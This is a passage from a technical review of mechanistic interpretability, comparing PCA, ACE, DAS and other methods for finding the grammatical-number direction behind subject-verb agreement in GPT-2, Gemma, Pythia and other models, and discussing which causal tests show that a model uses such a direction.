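2. For each sentence, compute the gradient g_i of the output of interest, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in the activation. Stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix J.
3. Compute HJᵀ. Its entry in row *i* and column *k* is h_i · g_k, which estimates how much the output for sentence *k* would change if one added sentence *i*'s deviation from the mean to its activation.
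4. Apply SVD to this matrix. Take the leading left singular vectors U_r, which are patterns across sentences, and turn them back into directions among the activations by computing HᵀU_r. Schiffman calls the subspace that these directions span the algorithmic core.

In the simplest case, the output is linear and every sentence has the same gradient g. HJᵀ then has a single nonzero singular value, and ACE returns one direction, proportional to Sg, where S is the covariance matrix. If the output depends only on the position along d, ACE returns d exactly in the toy example with a variance of 5 along d and an uncorrelated nuisance of variance 9, while PC1 points along the nuisance. In the correlated example, ACE is 11° off, compared with 32° for PC1. Some error remains because ACE's direction depends on the covariance as well as the gradient.

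If the output responds equally to all directions, ACE gives the same result as PCA. If the gradient equals the weights of a least-squares prediction of the singular and plural labels, ACE gives the difference of averages, d. Those weights are w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, where y contains the labels, and multiplying them by HᵀH leaves Hᵀy, which is proportional to d.

### One agreement axis in six models

Schiffman applied ACE to GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. He used 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", half with plural subjects, and split them evenly between extraction and testing. Some templates added words at the beginning or end, used a relative clause or were deliberately ungrammatical ("There key near the boxes"). The output was the summed logits of *are* and *were* minus those of *is* and *was*.

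Schiffman extracted a direction from the residual stream at the last position in every layer and chose the layer where reversing the activations along it had the largest effect. In all six models, this layer was in the last eighth of the network. ACE can return many directions here, because the gradient can differ between sentences, but one direction dominated. In five models, the square of the largest singular value was between 40 and 531 times the square of the next largest. The ratio for GPT-2 Large was far higher, which he attributes to the chosen layer. That layer comes after the final normalisation, so the logits are a linear function of the activation and only one direction is possible. One layer earlier, the ratio was still about 2,500.

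The next table shows the effect of intervening on this single axis, measured by AUC, the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher score for plural verbs than a singular prompt does. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a complete reversal.

| Model | No intervention | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
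| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Keeping only the axis made every model better at agreement, and removing it made every model worse than chance. The distractors probably explain both results, because in these prompts they always had the opposite number to the subject. If the other directions carry the distractor's number, they push the model towards the wrong verb. Removing them would then improve agreement, and keeping only them would make the model choose the wrong verb more often than the right one.

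An AUC compares prompts with each other, so a model could score well even if it preferred *is* after every subject. In individual predictions, the intervention can change which verb a model prefers. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis in one of the models lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman also reversed the axis while the models generated longer texts. At each step, his procedure checked whether one of the four verbs was a likely next word and, if so, pushed just hard enough to change the preference. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "that all men is created equal". Errors also appeared with verbs that he had not used to find the axis, such as *has* and *have*, which suggests that the axis represents number more generally.

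Schiffman measured each prompt's position along each model's axis and correlated these positions between models. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Much of this agreement is unavoidable, because any two axes that separate singular from plural will correlate. In the balanced toy example, number accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance along d, so two such models would have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8 even if the remaining variance was unrelated. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for the number of the subject and the distractor. This is stronger evidence of similarity, because it means the models also share something finer, such as which sentences have a clearly plural subject.

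### How PCA did in the same test

Schiffman compared the ACE axis with PC1, the difference of averages and the unembedding direction, which is the direction that most directly raises the logits of plural verbs relative to singular ones. In the test prompts, the subject and the distractor varied independently in grammatical number. PC1 was not both necessary and sufficient. The unembedding direction was sufficient but not necessary. The difference of averages was close to the ACE axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

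ACE therefore has little practical advantage for agreement. Anyone with labelled sentences can subtract two averages and get nearly the same direction without computing gradients. The comparison is still informative about PC1, because the labelled and gradient-based directions are nearly the same and PC1 performs worse than ACE.

Schiffman reports more detailed figures for PCA on another task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to predict *Mary*. ACE needed 16 to 143 directions in total across two token positions, and Schiffman compared them with the same number of principal components.

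| Subspace | AUC with only the subspace kept | AUC with the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.99–1.00 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.97–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 |
| Random | 0.50–0.52 | 0.98–1.00 |

The principal components contained enough information to produce the right name, but most models could still use other directions after the components were removed. Schiffman chose the number of ACE directions on these same prompts so that removing the directions would lower the AUC to 0.55 or less, which favours ACE. On a different set of prompts, removing the directions in the three GPT-2 models left an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55 for ACE and 0.70 to 0.92 for PCA, so ACE's advantage did not depend on that choice.

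PCA did as well as ACE in one of his experiments. He trained small transformers to predict sequences from a random process with four states, and both methods found nearly the same three-dimensional subspace. These models were trained only on this task, so almost all the variation in their activations was relevant to the output. The first three principal components contained 89% of the variance.

### Whole activations and the output of one head

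The PC1 results from Schiffman's agreement test and the Gemma experiments seem to conflict, but they come from applying PCA to different activations. Schiffman used the whole residual stream near the end of the model, which has to support the prediction of any possible next word. After "The key to the cabinets", the next word could be a preposition, a comma or *that*, as well as a verb. His prompts also varied in their nouns and templates, and half of them began with "In the past,". All of this adds variance in directions that have little to do with number.

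Ferrando and Costa-jussà instead used the output of one head selected by patching. In the covariance formula, choosing this head removes much of the nuisance variance from S_w, and their balanced pairs maximize p(1 − p).

The number direction can stop being PC1 even if the gap between singular and plural stays the same. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 5 along the number direction d and at most 2 in any other direction, so PC1 is d. The model then adds this output to a residual stream with a variance of 10 along an axis perpendicular to d. The gap between singular and plural is still 4 units, but PC1 of the sum follows the perpendicular axis.

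This explanation agrees with the CausalGym results, where PC1 of the residual stream had little effect on agreement, but it is not yet proven. Patching selects a head for its effect on the verb, which doesn't guarantee that most of the variance in its output comes from number. The two studies also applied different standards. The Gemma experiments did not include an ablation of PC1, so PC1 might be insufficient or unnecessary even in the Gemma head. To settle the question, one could compute PC1, the difference of averages and the ACE axis for the outputs of the same head, then ablate each.

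### PCA in general benchmarks

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether a method can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others, which the experiments on agreement do not test. For example, the experimenter gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces part of the activation with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the answer should change to *Asia*. But when the prompt is about which language people in Paris speak, the same replacement should leave the answer at *French*. The score is the average of the two success rates.

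A tilted PC1 can do badly on the second of these measures. In the correlated toy example, swapping along PC1 between an average singular and an average plural output covers 72% of the distance along d, but also moves the output by 1.8 units along the nuisance, nearly one standard deviation. If the model uses the nuisance to choose another word, that word may change too.

Huang and colleagues' test was more favourable to PCA than a test of PC1 alone would be. They computed all the principal components from unlabelled activations, then used labels to train a classifier to pick out the ones that predict each attribute. The best method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was still a form of DAS, trained to change the chosen attribute and preserve the others. RAVEL has an attribute called "Singular", but it belongs to individual verbs, so the benchmark does not test how a model carries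 number from a subject to a verb.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), summarises PCA's results on two newer benchmarks. AxBench tests how well methods detect concepts and steer models, and PCA did worse at both than most of the baseline methods, including SAEs. MIB tests how well methods locate the parts of a model that matter for a task. On MIB, PCA did better than SAEs in some settings but generally worse than simple supervised methods.

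Barez and colleagues give two reasons for these weak results. Much of the information in an activation depends on the context, so the variance over a whole dataset does not capture it. Principal components are also perpendicular to each other, whereas a model's features can overlap. They recommend PCA for small-scale settings and as a baseline. A few hundred minimal pairs and the output of one head are a small-scale setting, so the benchmarks don't justify rejecting the Gemma result, though they are a good reason not to expect the same success from PCA on a whole layer and an arbitrary collection of text.

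### Removing the competing variance

The covariance formula suggests that PCA will be more reliable if we increase the contribution of number or reduce that of everything else. Balancing the classes increases number's contribution. Paired differences mainly reduce the other contributions, by cancelling whatever the two sentences share.

In the toy case where PCA failed, the variance along d was 5 and the nuisance variance was 9. Suppose that 8 of those 9 units come from properties that both sentences of a minimal pair share, such as the distractor and the lexical meaning of the subject. Subtracting one sentence's output from the other's cancels those 8 units, and the remaining unit from each sentence gives a nuisance variance of 2. Along d, the differences have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2, so their mean square is 4² + 2 = 18. If PCA runs on the differences without centring them again,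 PC1 points along d, the number direction, because 18 is much larger than 2.

Schiffman used uncentred differences in this way for the task with Mary and John, replacing the activations in H with differences between paired prompts. For number, someone who knows which sentence of each pair is plural can get d directly by averaging the differences. PCA on the differences is more useful if the effect of number varies between sentences, since further components can show how.

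Pairing cannot remove the effects of anything that changes together with number. In the Spanish sentences from the Gemma experiments, the article and the verb of the relative clause also change, so their effects remain in the differences. If the distractor always has the opposite number from the subject, the difference combines the effects of both nouns. Changing only the subject within each pair avoids this problem, as does varying the distractor's number independently across the dataset.

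A related remedy works with covariances instead of individual pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* to find out why a head attends to a particular word. Many features can contribute to the attention score between a query vector q and a key vector k. To isolate one feature, they average the matrix qkᵀ over cases where the query and the key have the same value of that feature. They then subtract the average over cases where the values differ and everything else is held constant:

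ΔC = E[qkᵀ | same] − E[qkᵀ | different].

The contributions of the other features cancel in ΔC, so its SVD gives the directions that represent the chosen feature in the queries and in the keys. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature takes up.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on single attention heads that they had trained on artificial data with two known features. The method found the right number of dimensions for each feature unless the two together needed more dimensions than the head had. In that case, the head stored the features in overlapping directions, which made the method unreliable. When the researchers swapped the key vectors' coordinates for both features between two positions, all the attention moved from one position to the other. Swapping the coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

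This work concerns what a head attends to, but the same subtraction could help with its outputs. One would compute the covariance of a head's outputs for a mixture of singular and plural subjects, then subtract the covariance for singular subjects only. If the outputs have the same covariance S_w within both classes, S_w cancels and leaves p(1 − p)ddᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along d. In the example with variances of 5 along d and 9 along the nuisance direction, the subtraction gives 5 − 1 = 4 along d and 9 − 9 = 0 along the nuisance direction.

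This would require less labelling than the difference of averages. A researcher would need one set of sentences with only singular subjects, but would not have to know the number of each subject in the mixed set. The two sets would have to match in every other respect, since any difference in their nouns, distractors or sentence structures would remain after the subtraction and could again produce the largest variance.

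## What shows that the model uses a direction?

Every search method returns some direction, whether or not the model does anything with it. A model uses a direction for agreement if the differences along it that arise between ordinary sentences help to decide the verb. Researchers offer six kinds of evidence for this. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Singular and plural subjects separate along the direction.
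2. Later neurons have input weights aligned with it.
3. Steering along it changes the verb.
4. Swapping only this direction between the sentences of a minimal pair changes the verb.
5. Ablating it removes agreement.
6. The rest of the head's output has little effect on the verb.

A direction that the model does not use can pass each of these tests for a different reason, so each test needs its own controls.

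### Separation, alignment and steering

If the two classes separate, number is present at that point in the model, but later layers may not use it. Probes of BERT decoded number along certain directions, yet removing those directions barely affected the model's performance. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention a similar case outside grammar, in which the framing of a moral question can be decoded from a model's activations but has no measurable effect on its verdicts. Only an intervention can expose such a lack of effect. Held-out templates catch a simpler mistake, where the direction separates something that was correlated with number in the sample, such as a distractor that always had the opposite number.

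A neuron whose input weights point along the direction will respond if the activation moves that way, but ordinary sentences may never move it that way, or the neuron may not affect the verb. The match may also be due to chance, because researchers usually look for the best match among thousands of neurons. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. A random direction in its residual stream typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the input weights of any one neuron, but about 0.09 with those of the best match in a layer. Researchers can repeat the search with random directions to see how close a match arises by chance, and ablate the matching neurons to see whether they affect the verb.

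Steering shows that moving a head's output along the direction can change the verb, but not that the model normally uses the direction to choose the verb. For example, subtracting the unembedding column for *is* from the column for *are* gives a vector that favors *are*. Adding enough of this vector to the output of a late head will make *are* more likely, even if that head has never encoded number.

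Random directions of equal length would not reveal this, because they would have a much smaller effect than the vector for *are*. They only rule out the length of the push as the explanation for its effect. A better control is to push by the natural step size, d · a, which is the distance between the singular and plural averages along the direction. If the head's outputs never differ along a direction, its natural step is zero, and a push of that size does nothing. Checking tokens unrelated to number also helps, because a push that damages the model will change their probabilities too.

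### A three-unit network that passes the stronger tests

Swapping between minimal pairs has the natural step built in, because the source sentence supplies the new value along the direction. It can still go wrong, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network that has only three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are

h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3 = x.

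Only the unit h_3 carries the input to the output. The unit h_1 also varies with the input, but it is causally disconnected because its weight in the output is zero. The unit h_2 is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would change the output if set to another value.

Let x be −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and let a positive output mean a plural verb. The table shows what happens to a singular input when an experimenter replaces its values with those from the plural input. The direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one and leaves out h_3.

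| Change to the singular run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Swap h_1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Swap h_2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Swap h_3 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Swap along a | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |
| Swap everything except a | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Mean-ablate a | (−½, ½, −1) | 0 |

Swapping along a reverses the output completely, although swapping h_1 or h_2 alone has no effect. The two sentences differ in h_1, so they have different positions along a. Moving the activation along a to match the source shifts both units, and the output changes because h_2 takes the value 1, which no input produces.

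In the last two rows, ablating a removes the preference entirely, which is meant to show that agreement depends on the direction. Swapping everything except a changes nothing, as if the rest of the activation hardly mattered. Swapping a also has the same effect as swapping all three units. Splitting a up shows that these results are misleading. Without its disconnected part, only h_2 remains, and swapping h_2 does nothing.

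Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly a convention in such a small network. Rotating the hidden layer would give the direction *a* the role of h_3 and make one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant. The distinction is less arbitrary in a real model, where attention heads and MLPs are separate components that do different work.

Ablation can also mislead because it may damage the model in general, or remove a property that merely correlates with number. Ablating random directions and checking unrelated tokens would reveal general damage, and testing sentences that vary the two properties independently would show which one matters. The test on the rest of the head's output is easiest to pass wrongly when the head does nothing, because its remaining 255 dimensions will then have little effect whichever direction one sets aside. It is therefore essential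 to compare their effect with that of the whole head.

### A direction in a layer that contributes nothing

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task in which Mary and John go to a store and the model has to predict *Mary*. According to an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, at the last position four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first, and three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to attend to the right name. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

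Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the 3,072 hidden activations of this MLP. They trained a second direction on the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry the signal. Then they swapped the activations' components along each direction between sentences with opposite name orders, and measured the percentage by which the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name fell. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher one.

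| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

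Swapping a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later. The DAS direction lay partly in those dimensions, and most of its effect disappeared when the researchers removed that part of the direction.

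Testing on held-out templates did not reveal the problem, because the direction generalised well to sentences with different names, objects, places and wording. Randomising the MLP weights was a more revealing control. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in it, with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such directions could therefore also exist in an agreement circuit where a head passes number to neurons several layers later.

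The residual stream direction, by contrast, lost little of its effect when the researchers removed the part of it that the three name-reading heads cannot read. They used this part as a stand-in for a disconnected part because every part of the residual stream is visible to at least one later component. They also computed the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of these heads from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a position has to pass, and not relying on the effect on the output alone.

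Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion" in a 2024 reply. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argue that such effects can be meaningful, and that substantiated cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They may have a point, because the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel, and swapping only one would reveal an effect that swapping the whole layer hides. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because the effect survives random weights and because every MLP along the way would need such a pair of signals. The dispute is partly about what counts as structure. The −8% for the whole layer is more relevant to what the model does with ordinary sentences, because any cancelling signals would cancel in those sentences too.

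### Why a learned direction can outdo the whole activation

The MLP direction is an extreme case of something common. DAS directions often have a larger effect than the entire activation that contains them, as in the CausalGym results for pythia-1b. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and destination activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference. For small changes, the effects are

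whole activation: w · Δ

one direction a: (w · a)(a · Δ).

The effects of an activation's components along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way. The last of the six tests also adds less than it seems to, because the effect of the remaining directions is, at least approximately, the head's effect minus the direction's effect.

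How far a direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For angles below 90°, the largest possible effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole, and the direction halfway between w and Δ achieves it. In the three-unit network, Δ is proportional to (1, 0, 1) and w is (0, 2, 1). The angle is about 72°, so some direction has 2.1 times the effect of swapping all three units.

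Swapping only the component along w, the direction to which later layers respond, has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation. So does swapping only the component along Δ, the direction in which the activations differ. Swapping therefore can't distinguish these two directions, even when the angle between them is large.

The loss that DAS usually minimises keeps falling as the source's verb becomes more probable, which can push DAS beyond the natural effect towards the halfway direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first looked at the last residual stream vector before the output, where swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the models' median effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the natural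 effect. When they changed only the loss, so that it penalised any departure from the natural effect, the effect of DAS was typically within about 3% of the natural one.

DAS also exceeded the natural effect for agreement. CausalGym's agreement pairs change the subject noun along with its number, so Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt them to change only the number. DAS still exceeded the natural effect in all 84 combinations, and each model's median was between 1.20 and 2.14 times the natural effect.

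In six smaller models, swapping the direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the DAS swap changed the output even though swapping the whole activation, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. A swap can change how strongly later heads attend to the altered position, and holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the DAS swap's excess effect over the whole-activation swap.

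These results change how two earlier comparisons should be read. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code passes the token positions of the two sentences in the wrong order, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected the order, the difference of averages and the probes performed nearly as well on those tasks as the whole activation, and DAS still performed better than it. PCA remained weak on most of them, so the error does not explain its poor results.

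In the sentiment experiments, DAS scored 109.8% on a scale where swapping the whole activation gives exactly 100%. A rerun with the original code gave 114.7%, but the uncertainty ranged from 85% to 137%, so the true score may not exceed 100%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of the whole activation at the same site. If the learned effect is larger, the difference reflects the training objective and is not extra evidence for the direction. If the whole activation has no effect, a successful swap along one direction is not evidence that the model uses the site.

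### Why PC1 is less exposed

PCA never sees the output, so it has no reason to include a dormant direction. The mathematics also prevents it from doing so. Let u be a unit direction along which the activations do not vary. Then Su = 0, where S is the covariance matrix. PC1 satisfies Sa = λa, so

u · a = (uᵀSa)/λ = 0.

In the three-unit network, PC1 is (1, 0, 1)/√2, with no weight on the dormant unit. Swapping along it turns (−1, 0, −1) into (1, 0, 1), which is what the network computes for a plural input.

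Dormant directions in a real model will vary a little. If the standard deviation along u is σ_u, then the covariance between u and PC1 cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, σ_u√λ. Dividing by λ gives

|u · a| ≤ σ_u/√λ.

A direction with 1% of PC1's variance can thus have a weight of at most 0.1. Suppose the two sentences of a minimal pair lie one standard deviation on either side of the mean along PC1, so that they are 2√λ apart. Swapping along PC1 then moves the activation along any direction u by at most 2√λ × σ_u/√λ = 2σ_u, which is two standard deviations for that direction. The swap therefore cannot push the activation far outside its usual range along a nearly constant direction. In the three-unit network, by contrast, swapping along the mixed direction moves h_2 by one unit, although the standard deviation of h_2 is zero.

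This protection applies to swaps but not to steering, where the experimenter chooses the size of the step. A step ten times as long as the natural one can move the activation by up to 20 standard deviations along u. A large enough step can activate a dormant pathway even along a well-chosen PC1.

PC1 can also contain parts that no later component uses. In the three-unit network, half of its squared length falls on the disconnected unit h_1. This doesn't weaken a swap, but part of a push along PC1 has no effect, and PC1 has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the output weights (0, 2, 1). A low similarity with a neuron's input weights would therefore not prove that PC1 is the wrong direction. If h_1 also varied strongly with an unrelated property, such as the topic of the sentence, PC1 would turn towards that property, and swapping along it between minimal pairs would have little effect.

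PC1 may miss grammatical number, and a swap along it will usually reveal this because the verb hardly changes. Learned searches tend to fail in the opposite way, by finding a direction that changes the verb more than the model's own processing does. This looks like success unless one compares the effect with that of swapping the whole activation.

### What the Gemma and Pythia directions have passed

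The table compares the PC1 that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in the main agreement head of Gemma 2B with the DAS direction that Yao and colleagues found in the main agreement head of pythia-1b. A dash means the paper's main text gives no result.

| Test | Gemma 2B, PC1 | Pythia-1b, DAS direction |
|---|---|---|
| Classes separate | Passed in English and Spanish | – |
| Later weights aligned | Partly: neurons respond to the head's output, but no comparison with PC1 itself | – |
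| Steering | Passed, without random directions | – |
| Swap between minimal pairs | – | Passed, with 1.05 times the effect of the whole head |
| Ablation | – | Passed, with slightly more effect than ablating the whole head |
| Rest of the head does little | – | Passed |
| New material | Spanish sentences | New pairs from the same template |

The two results have almost no tests in common. Gemma's PC1 has passed the weaker ones, even with an unusually demanding change of material from English to Spanish. The problem that Makelov and colleagues describe is unlikely to apply, because PC1 is not a dormant direction and patching the whole head had already changed the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà matched the size of the steering step to the length of the head's output in one version of their paper and tuned it on validation data in the other. Neither choice guarantees a natural step, so whether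 the step was natural remains open. Most other top predictions stayed the same after steering, which is some evidence against general damage.

The Pythia direction has passed the stronger tests, and the most reassuring result is its ratio of 1.05 to the whole head. Yao and colleagues searched in the value output, and W_O need not discard any of its dimensions, unlike the output matrix of an MLP. The value output therefore has no large disconnected region like the one in GPT-2's MLP. DAS could still have included a dormant direction, and the three-unit network shows that swapping, ablation and the test of the remaining dimensions would not reveal it. Swapping the whole head shows that the head carries number, but it is less certain that the DAS direction is exactly the one along which the head's outputs differ.

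Schiffman's agreement axis in six models also passed tests in which he kept, removed and reversed it. But the axis lies near the end of each network, where nearly every influence on the verb has to pass, so these results provide little evidence about where each model determines number.

The ratio for Pythia gives a rough estimate of the angle θ between the change in the head's output and the direction to which later layers respond. If DAS reached the largest possible effect, then ½(1 + 1/cos θ) = 1.05 and θ is about 25°. The DAS direction would then lie about 12° from the difference between the singular and plural averages. If DAS stopped short of the maximum, θ is larger. For comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7° just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. If PC1 of the same head matches the difference between the averages, swapping along it should give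 a sufficiency of about 68%, the same as the whole head and only three or four points less than DAS.

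## Is number one direction in every sentence, language and model?

The Gemma and Pythia directions each come from one head selected by patching, and mostly from one type of sentence. Other models may have no such head. A direction that separates "The executive that embarrassed the manager" from its plural counterpart may also fail when the subject comes right before the verb, or in a language whose verbs mark more than English verbs do.

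### The search for an agreement head in GPT-2

The first systematic search, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), found no head like the one in Gemma. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. For every head in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, they left the prompt unchanged, set the head to the value it would have had with a subject of the opposite number, and measured the change in the preferred verb form.

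No head had a consistent effect across the structures. Head 11 of layer 11 came closest, but its effect was usually small. For most structures, the effects of all the heads added up to roughly zero, and Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these effects "may simply be noise".

Their measure makes contributions from many heads hard to see. They divided the probability of the wrong verb by that of the right one and recorded the relative change in this ratio. The Gemma and Pythia studies instead used the logit difference, the logarithm of such a ratio. In pythia-1b, changing the subject changes the average logit difference by 6.96, which multiplies the ratio by about 1,050. Swapping the output of the main head changes the logit difference by 4.73, which multiplies the ratio by about 113. The head therefore accounts for 68% of the change in the logit difference but only 11% of the change in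 the ratio. If ten heads each supplied a tenth of the logit change, swapping any one of them would only double the ratio, and each would seem to account for 0.1% of the total change.

A second possible reason is that the swap did not change the heads' value vectors. Finlayson and colleagues took their approach from a study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, which swapped only a head's attention weights. If they did the same, the value vectors in the average Σ_j A_ij v_j still came from the original subject. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the subject, whether singular or plural, would then show no effect, even if its output determined the verb. Patching the whole output, as in Gemma, changes both the weights and the values.

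Since the swap showed so little, Finlayson and colleagues also set each head's output to zero. This gave more consistent results and pointed to head 10 of layer 0, which always attended to the second word of the prompt. Zeroing removes everything a head does, so a large effect doesn't show that the head carries information about number. The last layers also contributed to agreement for most structures, but no single head there stood out.

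Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for units smaller than heads. Their method takes one attention or MLP block at a time and learns which of its neurons to keep so that the block's outputs fall into two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In an attention block, a "neuron" here means a column of a weight matrix. They then removed these neurons from the full model and checked whether the model still preferred *is* after singular subjects and *are* after plural ones.

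In GPT-2 Small, removing the neurons found in the attention block of layer 6 substantially hurt agreement, both in new sentences with one distractor and in sentences with two, which the search had not used. Removing the same number of random neurons from the rest of the block made no difference. Heads 0, 3 and 7 of the block appeared to matter most. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked *were* near the top of its list of likely next words. When the neurons were removed, *were* fell to the bottom of the list and *is* appeared on it, while the other candidates stayed similar.

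In GPT-2 Medium, the same procedure found no block whose removal did as much damage. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may each compute the subject's number, so that any one of them is enough. They also scored each answer only as right or wrong, which can hide a large effect. For example, Pythia-1b's main head supplies two thirds of the preference for the correct verb, yet the model would still get many sentences right without it.

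Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, studied whole heads in GPT-2 Small. He ranked them by patching, added them one at a time to a candidate circuit, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from randomly chosen prompts. For prompts such as "Alice", which should continue with *walks*, 12 heads in seven layers reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. But every subject in these prompts is singular, so heads that always favour the singular form would also do well. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads scored only 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.88 for the full model.

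Africa sorted heads from the 12-head circuit into four loose types. Some attend mainly to the subject, some spread their attention over the sentence, one attends to *and*, and others hardly respond to number. The first two types resemble L17H4 and L13H7 in Gemma 2B. However, he based the types on attention maps for four short sentences, and he notes that some heads may simply attend to the first token.

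| Study | Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Gemma 2B | Swap the output of one head | Largest effect in head 7 of layer 13 |
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Swap one head | No consistent effect |
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Set one head to zero | Head 10 of layer 0 stands out |
| Lepori and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Remove selected neurons from one block | Largest loss in the attention block of layer 6 |
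| Lepori and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Remove selected neurons from one block | No block stands out |
| Africa | GPT-2 Small | Replace all heads outside a chosen set | 12 heads for singular subjects, poor results for plural ones |

The studies of GPT-2 Small disagree about where agreement happens. Since they examine the same model, their choice of intervention and sentences must explain much of the difference. None of them is known to repeat the Gemma test, which swaps each head's full output between minimal pairs with ordinary singular and plural nouns and then measures the logit difference, so their results don't contradict the Gemma finding. They are still a reason not to assume that every model has a main agreement head, as are the Pythia training runs, in some of which no head carried half the signal.

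### Many heads can write along one direction

A single direction can still encode number even if agreement is spread over many heads, because the residual stream adds up the heads' outputs. Suppose ten heads each move the activation by 0.4 units along the same vector when the subject changes from singular to plural. Together they move it by 4 units, and later layers can use that one direction to distinguish singular from plural. Many heads could have produced the axis near the output of Schiffman's six models in this way.

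PCA of the individual heads would probably miss a number signal that is spread over several of them. With equally many singular and plural subjects, a gap of 4 units between the two groups in one head adds a variance of 4. If the signal is spread over ten heads with a gap of 0.4 in each, it adds a variance of only 0.04 per head, and almost any other variation would determine PC1. PCA on a single head therefore depends on the signal being concentrated there.

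In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a linear subspace of a model's representations holds all its information about verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural). They trace this hypothesis to Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on gender in word embeddings. They judge a subspace by criteria that rely on the model's own distribution over words and account for other features that merely correlate with number.

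Erasing the subspace removed most of the information about verbal number. In two language models, the subspace for at least one of the concepts studied could also be used to control which value of that concept the next word had. These results are evidence that the representation is largely linear, but they don't show that number is a single direction, because a linear subspace can have many dimensions.

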